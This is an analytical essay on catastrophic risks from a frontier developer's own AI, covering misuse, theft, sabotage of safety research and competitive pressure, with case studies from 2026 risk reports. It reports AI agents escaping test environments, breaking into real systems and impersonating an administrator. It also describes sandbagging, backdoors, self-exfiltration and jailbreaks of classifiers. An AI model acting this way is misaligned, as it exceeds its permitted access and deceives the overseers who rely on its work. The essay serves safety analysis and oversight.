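# Reducing the risks from an AI developer's own systems: catastrophe, theft and spread of key software, and pressure on competitors

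## The four kinds of risk from a developer's own AI

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains some of the most capable AI models of its time, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Researchers and the companies themselves worry that these models could contribute to an extreme catastrophe, meaning mass death or a takeover in which AI systems or a small group of people strip democratic governments of their power. Part of that risk comes from other companies' models, and a single developer has limited influence over it. The rest comes from the developer's own AI, and it takes four forms. First, the model might cause a catastrophe or help a user cause one. Second, someone might steal the software. Third, the model might corrupt the research meant to keep later models safe. Fourth, competitors who learn of the model might rush to match it and skip precautions.

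*Planning for Extreme AI Risks* (Clymer, 2025) lists these four risks for an imagined company, Magma. Joshua Clymer posted it on January 29, 2025, on the AI Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research. By that April, Clymer was working at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and was a lead author of *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025), on the risks of AI that does AI research. Clymer offers the plan as an informal summary of a worldview, not as polished advice to companies. It gives each risk a single line, so much of the detail must come from other sources.

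### Magma and its goals

Magma's only aim is to make takeover by AI or by people less likely, even where that requires dangerous actions. Revenue and good public relations matter only as means to that aim. Magma is deliberately unlike any real company, partly so that Clymer can ask what a developer would do if it cared about nothing else.

Much depends on Clymer's assumptions, which are that Magma is within a few months of the frontier in early 2025, that AI will be able to take over AI research and development within three years at the latest, and that better software alone might then produce vastly superhuman AI within a year. Magma does not know how hard it is to make AI safe, so Clymer does not have it stake everything on shutting the field down at once. If software progress can be that fast, a stolen copy or a few months' lead could matter a lot, and AI systems would be doing the research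 that someone might want to sabotage. If progress is slow, theft and rivalry look more like ordinary problems for a technology company.

Clymer's three years end around the start of 2028. In its February *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic judged Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable model, to be far from fully automating research in key fields. By August the company was seeing signs of acceleration in automated research, according to Axios's *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The assumption about timing therefore looks less bold than it did in early 2025. The assumption that a sprint to superhuman AI would follow is still a conjecture, since nobody has yet reached the point where it would begin.

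Magma has three goals: to reduce the risks from its own AI; to reduce the risks from other developers' AI, for instance by giving away safety research or arguing for regulation; and to gain access to more powerful AI, which would help with the first two. These goals conflict, and Clymer adds rules for setting priorities and three points at which the plan might end. The four kinds of risk all fall under the first goal.

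### Weights, insights and access

Training a model means adjusting an enormous set of numbers, called weights, until the model performs well. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model or train it further, and further training may stop it from refusing harmful requests. Algorithmic insights are the methods and research knowledge used in training, which are held in code, documents and people's heads. Clymer points out that an employee can reveal an insight in conversation, but not the weights. Clymer thinks the weights are easier to protect and probably more important to protect.

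Most customers don't have access to the model's weights. They use an API (application programming interface), through which their software sends requests to the developer's computers and receives answers, so the developer keeps a good deal of control. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, lists what the developer can do with that control: train the model to refuse dangerous requests, monitor for such requests, and restrict some abilities to vetted users. The paper treats security against theft separately, because none of those measures can restrain someone who has the weights.

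A company can also deploy a model without releasing it. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, its staff used the model for research, training other models and security, in some cases with no human operator. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed "Model 2", which it planned to keep for internal use. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) notes that Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of how well a model could stand in for the company's researchers, against 50.3% for Mythos 5. Outside customers cannot misuse an internal model, but a thief could still take it, and it could still sabotage the work around it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for catastrophic risk, therefore requires the company to publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than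 any model it has already analysed in public.

### Direct, proliferation, sabotage and competition risk

Direct risk is the risk that the developer's AI itself causes an extreme catastrophe, whether acting on its own or for a user. Clymer's one-line definition mentions only AI systems, but Magma's aim includes takeover by people, so direct risk also covers a person who does terrible things with the model through its normal channels. An example from Anthropic's policy is someone with an undergraduate science degree getting enough help from a model to make and use a biological weapon.

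Proliferation risk is the risk that key software, or the capability it gives, reaches people or AI systems outside the developer's control. For example, a foreign intelligence service could copy the weights from the company's servers and run the model on its own chips, where nobody monitors the requests. Capability can also spread without theft, through AI that helps other researchers advance. Clymer expects this to be the main early danger once AI greatly speeds up software research.

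Sabotage risk is the risk that the AI undermines the work of keeping AI safe. Anthropic's February report gives the example of a model that alters the results of safety research, deliberately or inadvertently. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, writing on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog, describe simulations in which AI agents covertly changed code, and others in which they mislabelled transcripts to influence what happened later. These were invented high-stakes scenarios, so they show that models can behave this way but provide little evidence of how often they do so in real work.

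An act of sabotage need not hurt anyone by itself. It raises the odds of a disaster later, and Anthropic explains with a small calculation why that can matter nearly as much. Suppose a catastrophe has a 4% chance of happening, and sabotage pushes this up by half, to 6%. The expected harm from the sabotage is then half the expected harm from the original danger. (The 4% is only for illustration; the increase of one half is Anthropic's.)

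Competition risk is the risk that the AI makes rivals move faster and take less care. Say Magma announces a model that can do a week of engineering unaided, and a worried competitor gives its safety testers ten days instead of the planned two months. The world is now more dangerous, even though Magma's model has harmed nobody and none of its software has leaked. Clymer attributes this pressure to knowledge that the model exists and to how widely the developer deploys it. Keeping a model internal therefore helps only partly. Model 2 stayed inside Anthropic, but rivals could read about it in the company's own risk report. Mowshowitz guesses at several plausible reasons Anthropic held it back, one being that a release might accelerate others. This reason is ambiguous in Clymer's terms, because a release could accelerate rivals by frightening them, which is competition risk, or by giving them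 a better research tool, which is proliferation.

Direct risk and sabotage risk both concern what the AI does. Direct risk is the risk that its actions cause a catastrophe, while sabotage risk is the risk that they make a later one more likely. Proliferation risk concerns who gets the AI, and competition risk concerns how others react to it.

### Two cases on the border

If criminals steal a model's weights and use the model to plan an attack with a pathogen, the case belongs under proliferation on Clymer's list. It looks like direct risk because the developer's AI helped to kill people, but the developer's last real chance to act came before the theft. By the time of the attack, the developer can no longer see the requests or close the account, and the thieves may have trained the model to stop refusing.

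Anthropic's policy, by contrast, has no separate threshold for theft. It recommends that a developer whose model could help with chemical or biological weapons make a strong argument that neither its products nor its stolen weights would make people significantly more likely to cause catastrophe. Considering the two together makes sense because how much a theft matters depends on what the stolen model can do, and a company with one team testing for dangerous knowledge and another guarding the servers might never combine their findings. Clymer's version makes it clearer who is responsible for preventing theft. Both approaches seem workable, as long as nobody counts the same attack twice when adding up the risks.

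A model that copies its own weights to outside computers, known as self-exfiltration, is harder to classify. Clymer calls it proliferation to a rogue AI. Anthropic makes it one of eight pathways under sabotage. Shah and colleagues discuss a model that recruits a malicious person to help it get out, and call this a combination of misuse and misalignment. They use "misalignment" to mean an AI knowingly causing harm against its developer's intent. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) lists "self-proliferation" among dangerous capabilities. The classifications differ because the escape is something the AI does and also changes who has the AI, so two of Clymer's questions apply.

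The defences also overlap, but not completely. A hardware limit on how much data can leave the building, one of the ideas Clymer mentions, would stop a copy of the weights from getting out whether a spy or the model had made it. But a model that writes code inside the company is already past many of the barriers that keep outsiders out. The company therefore has to monitor its behaviour too, and Shah and colleagues recommend treating it as an untrusted insider. For mixed cases, they would mainly combine the measures from each area. That seems right, and it means the label matters less than whether the security and alignment teams each assume the other is handling the problem.

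### Other ways to sort the same dangers

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) sorts risks by cause into malicious use (intentional), an AI race (environmental), organizational risks (accidental) and rogue AIs (internal). Clymer's direct risk falls under malicious use if a person meant harm and under rogue AIs if the AI did. Leaks and theft go under organizational risks, next to weak safety culture. The larger difference is over racing, which the paper treats mostly as pressure on companies to deploy unsafe systems. Clymer's competition risk is the pressure that one company puts on the others, including through its announcements.

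Sorting risks by cause, as Hendrycks and colleagues do, lets a reader follow how one leads to another. In their example, a race leads a company to save money on information security, then one of its systems leaks and someone with bad intentions uses it. On Clymer's list, the company's failure appears only once, as proliferation, and the pressure that led to it falls under another company's competition risk.

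Another approach is to reserve the word "risk" for the final harm. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists four outcomes to avoid: loss of control, misuse, war between great powers, and authoritarian lock-in. Racing and proliferation worsen these risks, and good security reduces them. In a strict sense this is tidier, because neither copying a file nor hurrying a rival kills anyone by itself. It also includes war, which Clymer's list covers only to the extent that theft or a race makes war more likely. But it is less useful to a company deciding what to do next week, because the company can protect its servers but can't directly control whether there is a war.

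In late 2025, Saeri and colleagues surveyed 272 experts about 24 AI risks. "Competitive dynamics", or racing, tied with dangerous capabilities for the highest average severity, at 3.49 out of 5. The experts put the chance of catastrophic harm from competition within five years at 16.6% if organisations took no new precautions. Catastrophic harm here could mean a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, which is far less severe than a takeover, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their categories overlap. The figure is best read as a measure of how worried experts are about racing, and it doesn't show whether racing is a separate harm or a cause of the others.

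Shah and colleagues leave structural risks, the harms that arise between many actors with no single one at fault, out of their paper, partly because these are much harder for a developer to address. Clymer keeps the part that a developer can affect, which is the pressure from its own model. The list is useful to a company mainly because each entry points to decisions it can make without anyone else's agreement, such as how to train and monitor the model, how to guard the weights, what to announce, and how widely to deploy. Anthropic has moved in a similar direction in version 3 of its policy, which separates what the company expects to do regardless of its rivals from recommendations that would need the whole industry. A developer has the least control over competition risk, because its rivals decide how to respond to what it reveals.

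## Catastrophe through people misusing the model

A developer has more control over its customers than over its rivals, because customers' requests pass through its systems. That control matters because some people want to kill on a large scale and lack only the skill, which a capable model might supply.

### What the model adds

Anthropic begins its February account of this risk by noting that individuals and small groups sometimes attempt mass murder, often with modest resources. Terrorists have used chemical and biological weapons before, but rarely and with limited casualties. If a model raised novices to the level of experts, an attack that would have happened anyway could therefore kill far more people.

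The company concentrates on biology. The main obstacle to building a nuclear weapon is getting the materials, which a chatbot can't provide, but lack of knowledge is a bigger obstacle for someone trying to make a pathogen. An attacker using chemical weapons would probably need many smaller attacks to cause a catastrophe, and the authorities might catch them along the way, whereas a disease that spreads from person to person could cause one after a single attack.

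Anthropic ran a controlled trial to measure how much its models help people plan to acquire a biological weapon. Participants had two days to draft a plan, and the consulting firm Deloitte graded the results. People using only the internet scored 25%. People using Claude Opus 4 without its safeguards scored 63%, about 2.5 times as much, and people using the weaker Claude Sonnet 4 scored 42%. Anthropic had set 2.8 times as the level that called for stronger protections, but it applied them to Opus 4 anyway, describing this as a precaution. A similar trial of Meta's Llama 3 found no significant benefit for people with little training, according to *AI and biological risk forecasting key capability thresholds*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum.

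A good score on a written plan doesn't show that someone could build a working weapon, and every participant in the Opus 4 group still made critical mistakes. Anthropic admits that it doesn't know how skilled a real attacker would be, and that experts disagree about tacit knowledge, the practical skills that people learn in a laboratory and can't easily get from a text. Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* that developers take too much comfort from the need for tacit knowledge. One of their examples is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb. His case shows that a determined person can sometimes overcome this barrier, though chemistry may be a poor guide to how hard the biology would be.

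### Where developers draw the line

Anthropic's policy has two thresholds for these weapons. A model crosses the lower one if it can significantly help people with basic technical training to make or obtain, and then use, a weapon with serious potential for catastrophic damage. It crosses the higher one if it can replace the experts whose scarcity is now the main obstacle to developing new weapons. Anthropic has in mind a team with millions of dollars and some recent PhDs. With the model, this team could design and deploy something at least as destructive as COVID-19 without recruiting one of a few hundred leading specialists, whom it would need if it had only the best AI of 2023. Because the comparison is always with 2023, a model can't stay under the threshold merely because its competitors are equally helpful.

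OpenAI draws similar lines. Its Preparedness Framework (April 2025) rates a model's biological capability as "High" if the model gives novices with a basic technical background meaningful help in creating known threats, and as "Critical" if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat or can run the whole process itself through laboratory equipment. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) has one level, for models that would add expected harm on a severe scale by helping actors with low to medium resources. The companies roughly agree about amateurs. DeepMind's level is harder to apply using test scores alone, because expected harm also depends on how many people would try to cause it.

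The evidence below the higher threshold is mixed. In a trial that Anthropic described in February, PhD-level experts had to work out how to reconstruct a difficult virus, and their protocols averaged 5.6 critical failures. Anthropic considered 1.8 or more enough to rule out the dangerous capability. Other experts found Claude Opus 4.6 useful for the speed and breadth of research but poor at telling valuable ideas from implausible ones. The tests may have become less informative since then. In *Review of the CB risk determination*, outside reviewers of the later Claude Mythos 5.1 objected that Anthropic had developed no new automated tests for this threshold since at least May 28, 2026. They also estimated that the human participants in one design task had two to ten times the model's resources. If so, the comparison understates what the model can do.

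Anthropic has also changed the threshold. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* points out that the older wording covered AI that could "significantly help" the relevant actors. The August report concedes that the company's models may give such actors significant help, but finds that they do not meet the new standard of substituting for experts. A model may therefore well have crossed the old threshold and still be below the new one. Mowshowitz expects companies to reword a threshold when a seemingly harmless model crosses it, and to treat a clearly dangerous model as having crossed it even when it technically has not. That second behavior has limited the damage so far, since Anthropic put very broad biological classifiers on its newest public model anyway. But outsiders can't rely on a commitment if the company rewrites it as its models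 approach the threshold.

Both thresholds concern customers and thieves, but an employee could also misuse the model, particularly where the catastrophe is a small group seizing power. For models that can automate AI research, Anthropic's policy recommends that developers across the industry make sure even insiders with the highest access, including the chief executive, could not use the AI to cause a catastrophe. Internal tools are often less restricted than public products, so this would require usage rules for staff, strict separation of access, and monitoring. Anthropic itself plans to log all critical AI development and have AI search the logs for suspicious behaviour by staff and models.

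### One in 20,000 or one in 50

According to Mowshowitz's account of the August report, Anthropic estimates that each "threat actor" has a 1% to 10% chance of attempting to develop a novel weapon. Each attempt has a 1% to 10% chance of producing something much worse than COVID-19. If an attempt succeeds, the weapon has a 5% to 20% chance per decade of being used, mostly deliberately. The estimated chance of the whole sequence is between 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 50 per decade.

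For a single actor, the steps multiply as follows:

- Low end: 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.000005, or 1 in 200,000.
- High end: 0.10 × 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.002, or 1 in 500.

Both results are a tenth of the published totals, so the totals fit if there are about ten actors. That number is only inferred from the arithmetic, because Mowshowitz doesn't give one and asks how many actors Anthropic has in mind.

Anthropic argues that the sequence is highly unlikely because each step is unlikely. Mowshowitz distrusts this form of argument, and there are good reasons to. The first step may already have happened, since Anthropic itself cited credible evidence in February that secret weapons programmes exist. If one of the ten actors is certain to make an attempt and every other number stays the same, the low end of the estimate rises from 1 in 20,000 to about 1 in 1,800. This may overstate the correction, because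 a secret programme need not be trying to build something worse than COVID-19. Mowshowitz also finds the 5% to 20% estimate for use far too low, given the history of accidental releases, and notes that an actor might try more than once.

The steps also depend on each other. If the average actor has a 5% chance of trying and a 5% chance of succeeding, multiplying gives 1 in 400. But if half the actors have a 10% chance of each and the other half have no chance of either, the averages are still 5%, while the true average chance of doing both is 1 in 200. A government willing to break a treaty to build such a weapon probably also has the money to succeed, so multiplying the averages is likely to give too low a figure.

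The range is also wide, with its top 400 times its bottom, and expected harm depends mostly on the upper part of such a range. If each of Anthropic's three numbers is equally likely to fall anywhere between its limits, and there are ten actors, the average is about 1 in 260 per decade, much closer to the high end. Even a small probability can mean large expected damage. Anthropic calculates that if a disaster on the scale of COVID-19 had a 1% chance of happening each year, the expected damage could be hundreds of billions of dollars a year or more. At 1 in 50 per decade, or about 0.2% a year, it would still be tens of billions of dollars a year.

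These figures don't isolate the risk that AI adds, since a state could try without Claude. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, estimates that added risk for lone attackers. In its scenario, AI makes an extra 10% of people with science and engineering degrees able to synthesise a virus as complex as influenza, and also helps them plan an attack. The annual chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might then rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, or about 12,000 additional expected deaths a year. The estimate depends on AI giving that much help, and the trials struggle to establish whether current models do. It does suggest that amateurs could matter as much as state programmes, because there are so many more of them.

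### Refusals, classifiers and vetted users

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but this is a weak defence on its own. Many jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to answer requests it was trained to refuse, are public and work on most models. Anthropic therefore adds classifiers, separate AI systems that check requests and answers in real time and block the dangerous ones.

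Anthropic expects that a non-expert would need months to make a biological weapon, and dozens of answers from the model over weeks. The most worrying jailbreaks would therefore be "universal" ones, which work on question after question without making the model much less capable. Anthropic pays outside researchers up to $45,000 for finding a new one, and more than 100 of them take part each month. Between May 2025 and February 2026 it learned of no universal jailbreak in public circulation, though it took longer than it had hoped to fix those that researchers reported privately. Mowshowitz adds that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has been much better at finding new jailbreaks than Anthropic's other channels. The lack of known universal jailbreaks in public circulation is therefore somewhat less reassuring.

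Mowshowitz also questions the assumption about time, because an attacker might be stuck on a single problem that one good answer could solve. Anthropic acknowledges that it has no confident view on this. Its classifiers also try to block short exchanges, but it is less confident in them for those cases.

Classifiers also hinder legitimate biologists, so Anthropic exempts some customers after manual vetting. In February one life sciences company could use up to 10,000 exemptions, and a few hundred other people had them. A separate product for US government staff with security clearances has no such classifiers. Since November 2025, Anthropic has granted exemptions at large organisations to individual employees who need them, which leaves fewer accounts for an attacker to steal or exploit.

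The developer can also watch for suspicious patterns and close accounts. In September 2026, Anthropic reported five cases of possible biological misuse, and a review of 30 days of activity found about 35 research efforts that might be concerning, according to McPhillips, reporting for CNN. Some users had evaded regional restrictions or disguised the purpose of their work. One wanted help with a grant proposal for research that would make a virus more transmissible. Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons* notes that Anthropic did not allege that these researchers meant harm, because the same information can help make a vaccine or a weapon. A developer that closes accounts over biological research is therefore acting on ambiguous evidence, and will sometimes block useful medical work.

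Looking at many requests together should help with this, since a project can look dangerous even when none of its individual questions does. In February Anthropic played down after-the-fact monitoring for biological jailbreaks because the results were hard to act on. By August it was moving towards keeping data from its most capable models for 30 days, partly to spot such projects. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post by the security blogger at ai.rud.is, calls this ordinary security practice but predicts that heavily regulated customers will object, because they had been promised that nothing would be kept.

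### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

A developer can also restrict access to a whole model. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly* recounts that on April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced it would not open Claude Mythos Preview to the public because the model could find and exploit unknown security flaws in software. The company launched Project Glasswing, in which invited organisations use such models to secure critical software. The aim is for defenders to find and repair flaws before attackers have an equally good tool. According to The Next Web, the project found 10,000 critical flaws in a month. The benefit depends on how many of them the software's owners have fixed.

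Anthropic later released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It has the same weights as Mythos 5, the successor that remained invitation-only, but its classifiers block more. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* quotes Anthropic's announcement, which says that when the classifiers detect a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user is told. A false alarm therefore gives the user a worse answer instead of a refusal, which makes it easier for the developer to set the classifiers broadly.

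How long this restriction helps depends on how soon other developers release comparable models without it. ai.rud.is argues that models as capable as Mythos 5, such as GLM 5.3, are already available without such limits. If so, restricting Mythos 5 now adds little protection, even if it added more in April. That claim is only an opinion, however. The UK institute (AISI) found in 2025 that models with publicly downloadable weights trailed the best ones by six to ten months in its internal tests. The gap had narrowed by early 2026, but AISI did not predict whether the open models would match the later jump by Mythos Preview. A head start of some months seems a fair guess. That is enough time to patch a good deal of software, but it would do little for biology, which has no equivalent of a software update.

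Limited release also works only if access is actually limited. In April 2026, after an outside tip, Anthropic discovered that a few contractors at data-labelling companies had obtained a key that let them use its models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, they could use Mythos Preview, which was not available to the public at the time, without biological classifiers. Anthropic cut off this access within 90 minutes of learning of it and found that nobody had taken weights or customer data.

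### Eleven months without classifiers

The same contractor platforms had a much larger gap from May 2025, when Anthropic first deployed models with biological classifiers, until April 2026. During that time, the classifiers did not run on any traffic from the people Anthropic pays, through vendors, to give feedback on its models. Roughly 50,000 people had this access, and they generated about 133 million exchanges. The vendors had vetted these people, but Anthropic later judged that many vendors could not have screened out even the less sophisticated kind of attacker. A setting meant for internal use had switched off the blocking. It had also switched off the logging, so nobody received the warnings that would have revealed the problem.

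Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 search everything these people had written. It flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate safety testing. Staff read the 62, along with 30 of the test conversations, and found a few with possible dual uses but no clearly concerning misuse. Most conversations were also short. It is therefore unlikely that anyone got serious help with a weapon, though this conclusion depends on one model's ability to recognise a careful attacker's questions.

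The implications for Anthropic's earlier assurances are worse. In February the company repeated its earlier estimate that highly effective public jailbreaks would be available on at most one day in every five to ten. It said it would treat a classifier outage as similar to such a day but worse, and that it expected outages to be rare. By then, the classifiers had been off for contractors every day for about nine months. The February report did not consider the feedback platforms as a source of risk, and Anthropic has since raised its risk rating for that period from very low to low. The company now thinks it is more likely to have similar problems it doesn't know about. That seems right, and it is a reason to give less weight to any estimate that assumes the defences are switched on.

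### Cyberattacks

Criminals and spies already use AI heavily for hacking. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian-speaking espionage group that targeted more than 20 organisations, many of them in Ukraine, and automated much of the work with Claude. In one break-in, the group took more than 300,000 national identity records. A suspected affiliate of the extortion group ShinyHunters stole login credentials for over 40 companies' systems in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. These crimes are serious but fall far short of an extreme catastrophe. Anthropic found no malicious hacking with its Fable or Mythos models, so these cases involved weaker ones.

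AISI tests what stronger models could do by having them attack simulated company networks. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, a 32-step attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI reports that the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16 steps on average. GPT-5.5 later became the second model to finish the attack. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, AISI regards these skills as increasingly a by-product of general progress in programming and autonomy. A developer therefore can't keep a model from gaining them just by not training for them.

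These networks are easier to attack than a well-defended company's. AISI notes that they have no active defenders or defensive software, and that a model faces no penalty for setting off alerts. A finished run therefore shows that a model can link many steps into a whole attack, but not that it could do so while someone was trying to stop it.

Later models are considerably stronger. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, compares OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. In scenarios where a model has to plan a whole attack, adapt and recover from failures, the average success rate rose from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 59% for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6 Astra also solved 20 of 22 narrower tasks at least once.

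Under OpenAI's framework, a model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it can, without human help, find and exploit previously unknown flaws of all severities in many hardened, real-world critical systems. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal. In August OpenAI could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached this level and was slowing its release for that reason, Axios reported. Irregular's tests on real software and hardware leave doubt about whether Astra meets the first criterion. It succeeded at 39% of the challenges rated hard, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but solved none in the top category.

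Anthropic, by contrast, has no cyber threshold in its policy, and cyber is not among the four threats that its risk reports assess. Its February report hints that this is because defenders can patch software and may use AI to keep up with attackers, whereas it is hard to see how AI-assisted countermeasures could outweigh the danger from engineered pathogens. Mowshowitz understands the argument that hacking is not catastrophic enough by itself but thinks that a company has to deal with it in practice. ai.rud.is calls cyber the biggest driver of change in the August report, where it affected data retention and the rating for misalignment after models attacked real targets during tests. In its proposal for regulating AI developers, however, Anthropic (2026) recommends defining catastrophic risk in line with California's law SB 53, which covers some cyberattacks.

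The critics have the stronger argument. Anthropic may be right that biology is the greater danger, but it considered hacking dangerous enough to keep Mythos Preview from the public. It made that judgement at the time, not under a rule it had published in advance. OpenAI's threshold at least lets outsiders ask whether a model has crossed it and whether the company responded as promised.

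## Catastrophe through the model's own actions, including sabotage of safety work

A model can also do harm that nobody asked for. The danger is greatest where the model has the most access. In a pilot risk report, Anthropic (2025) focused on two such places, major governments and Anthropic itself.

### Damage that arrives later

An AI that writes much of a company's critical code could insert security flaws or manipulate decisions. Anthropic explained in February that the likelihood of this depends on how people use the AI. If models can't reliably carry out complex technical tasks and people review their work closely, the company considers serious harm very unlikely. If it used them like senior technical staff, with very little oversight, it would consider such harm "highly plausible", depending on whether the models had dangerous goals and how well people monitored them. Companies have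 a strong reason to move towards the second arrangement, because an AI doesn't save much time if people have to check every line it writes.

Sabotage of safety research should be listed as a separate risk because its effects come later and are harder to trace. Suppose a company asks its model to test whether a new training method makes AI less deceptive. The model deliberately runs a poor version of the experiment, the method appears to work, and the company uses it on the next model. Nobody has been hurt, and the records show only a mediocre experiment. But the company trusts the next model more than it should, gives it more access, and may ask it to help test the model after that.

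Developers already depend on models for this kind of evidence. Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic has a Mythos model check its training tasks for any that might reward seeking power, and that Claude wrote an official review of the company's August risk assessment. If a model corrupts such evidence, people may not know they need to respond, whereas they can see the damage from a direct attack.

Anthropic's risk reports list eight pathways to catastrophe. A model might hold back effort on safety research in general (sandbagging), undermine particular safety projects, plant backdoors in code for later misaligned models to use, or poison those models' training data. It might also copy itself to outside computers, keep running inside the company without permission, undermine research at other large AI developers, or undermine decisions in major governments.

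The list stayed the same between February and August 2026, but the definition around it narrowed. Anthropic's February version included research that a model corrupted inadvertently. The August version, retitled from "Sabotage" to "Misalignment in high-stakes settings", leaves out sloppy code and honest mistakes, according to Mowshowitz. An honest mistake in a safety experiment can mislead a company as badly as deliberate sabotage, although a misaligned model might introduce errors more consistently and in places where people are less likely to look.

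### How Anthropic breaks down the risk

In August, Anthropic defined a computation inside a model as misaligned if it could plausibly affect what the model does and a reasonable person who fully understood it would consider it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the principles that Anthropic trains Claude to follow. The definition doesn't require anyone to be able to observe the computation, so a model could be misaligned in this sense while producing an answer that looks fine.

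Anthropic then divides the risk into three classes. Known misalignment is the kind that the company has reason to think exists. Unknown pervasive misalignment would appear across a broad range of situations, so training and testing ought to reveal it. Unknown context-dependent misalignment would appear only in conditions narrow enough for tests to miss. The two unknown classes count only if they are severe, meaning that they could contribute to one of the eight pathways. For each class:

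risk = probability that it occurs × expected harm if it occurs × share of that harm not prevented

Adding the three results gives the risk from misalignment that arises naturally and follows one of the eight pathways. Anthropic argues separately that the pathways cover enough of the danger, and that the risk of someone deliberately making a model misaligned is low.

The company doesn't publish a number for each factor. The numbers below are invented to show how the calculation works, with harm on a scale where 100 is an extreme catastrophe.

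| Class of misalignment | Probability | Harm if it occurs | Share not prevented | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Unknown, context-dependent | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| Unknown, pervasive | 0.01 | 50 | 0.4 | 0.20 |
| Total | | | | 0.25 |

In this example, the least likely class contributes four-fifths of the risk. If its probability were 5% instead of 1%, the total would rise to 1.05, more than four times the original. An outsider would find it very hard to tell which probability is right, because nobody has seen anything in that class happen.

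Anthropic argues along similar lines. It considers the expected harm from both known and context-dependent misalignment low, though it is less confident about the latter. For pervasive misalignment, it relies mostly on the low probability that it exists. It argues that earlier Claude models behaved acceptably and that its tests of the current ones found no pervasive misalignment. It also cites experiments in which researchers made models misaligned on purpose. If pervasive misalignment did exist, the company thinks it only "somewhat likely" that its defences would prevent a catastrophe.

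These arguments also depend on the claim that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities yet, meaning roughly the ability to plan and carry out serious misbehaviour without leaving signs that people would notice. If that claim is true, the absence of such signs is good evidence that the models are not seriously misaligned. If it is false, several factors get worse together. In the invented example, if hidden misbehaviour raised the probability of pervasive misalignment to 5% and the share of harm not prevented to 90%, that row alone would become 2.25, and the total would be about nine times what it was. Mowshowitz similarly argues that the company is unlikely to have guarded against pervasive misalignment that it hasn't noticed.

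Anthropic has a reasonable answer for harms that take many steps. A model would probably have to try repeatedly, and people would need to notice only one attempt. To take another invented number, if they had a 30% chance of noticing each attempt, they would have a 97% chance of noticing at least one of ten independent attempts. But the attempts may not be independent, and if whatever hides the first also hides the other nine, the chance is still 30%.

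### From "very low" to "low"

In February, Anthropic rated this risk "very low but not negligible". In April, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview again rated it very low, but higher than for previous models. In August, the company raised the rating to "low", and Axios reported that the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents.

Anthropic thought its reasoning probably still supported "very low", but raised the rating to "low" because it had become less certain of that reasoning. Mowshowitz points out that the company also rated the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment as low, so the total could hardly be lower. Mowshowitz would lean towards "medium", but knows of no strict definition that separates "very low", "low" and "medium". Without one, the change of rating is hard to interpret except as a sign that Anthropic was more worried than before.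 When Anthropic published the August report, it had not yet reviewed the records of one of the most serious incidents, a test of Mythos 5 by the UK AI Security Institute.

### The incidents of 2026

The incidents all began in tests of hacking ability. Several were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to retrieve a protected piece of data, the flag, from a simulated network. Developers usually switch off a model's safeguards against hacking for these tests to learn what it can do.

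In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a sealed test environment by using an unknown software flaw.

According to Mowshowitz, the harm extended beyond Hugging Face to OpenAI itself, where the failures around the attack included accidental corruption of the company's training process and, in effect, of its safety research. This incident therefore comes closest of all to sabotage of safety work, though the agents did not need to care about safety research to damage it.

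In *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"*, Moody (2026) describes another OpenAI case, in which agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board for solving their tasks. They made some edits under a name almost identical to an administrator's. Moody objects to the word "rogue" as an unhelpful anthropomorphism, which is fair here because the agents were still working on the tasks people had given them.

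OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own tests. It searched 141,006 evaluation runs in which Claude might have had internet access and found three incidents of Claude breaking into real organisations' systems. The earliest had gone unnoticed for about three months, a delay that members of the US Congress complained about in a letter from Rep. Casar's office. In August the company found a fourth incident, from January, in records its first search had missed. It then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe.

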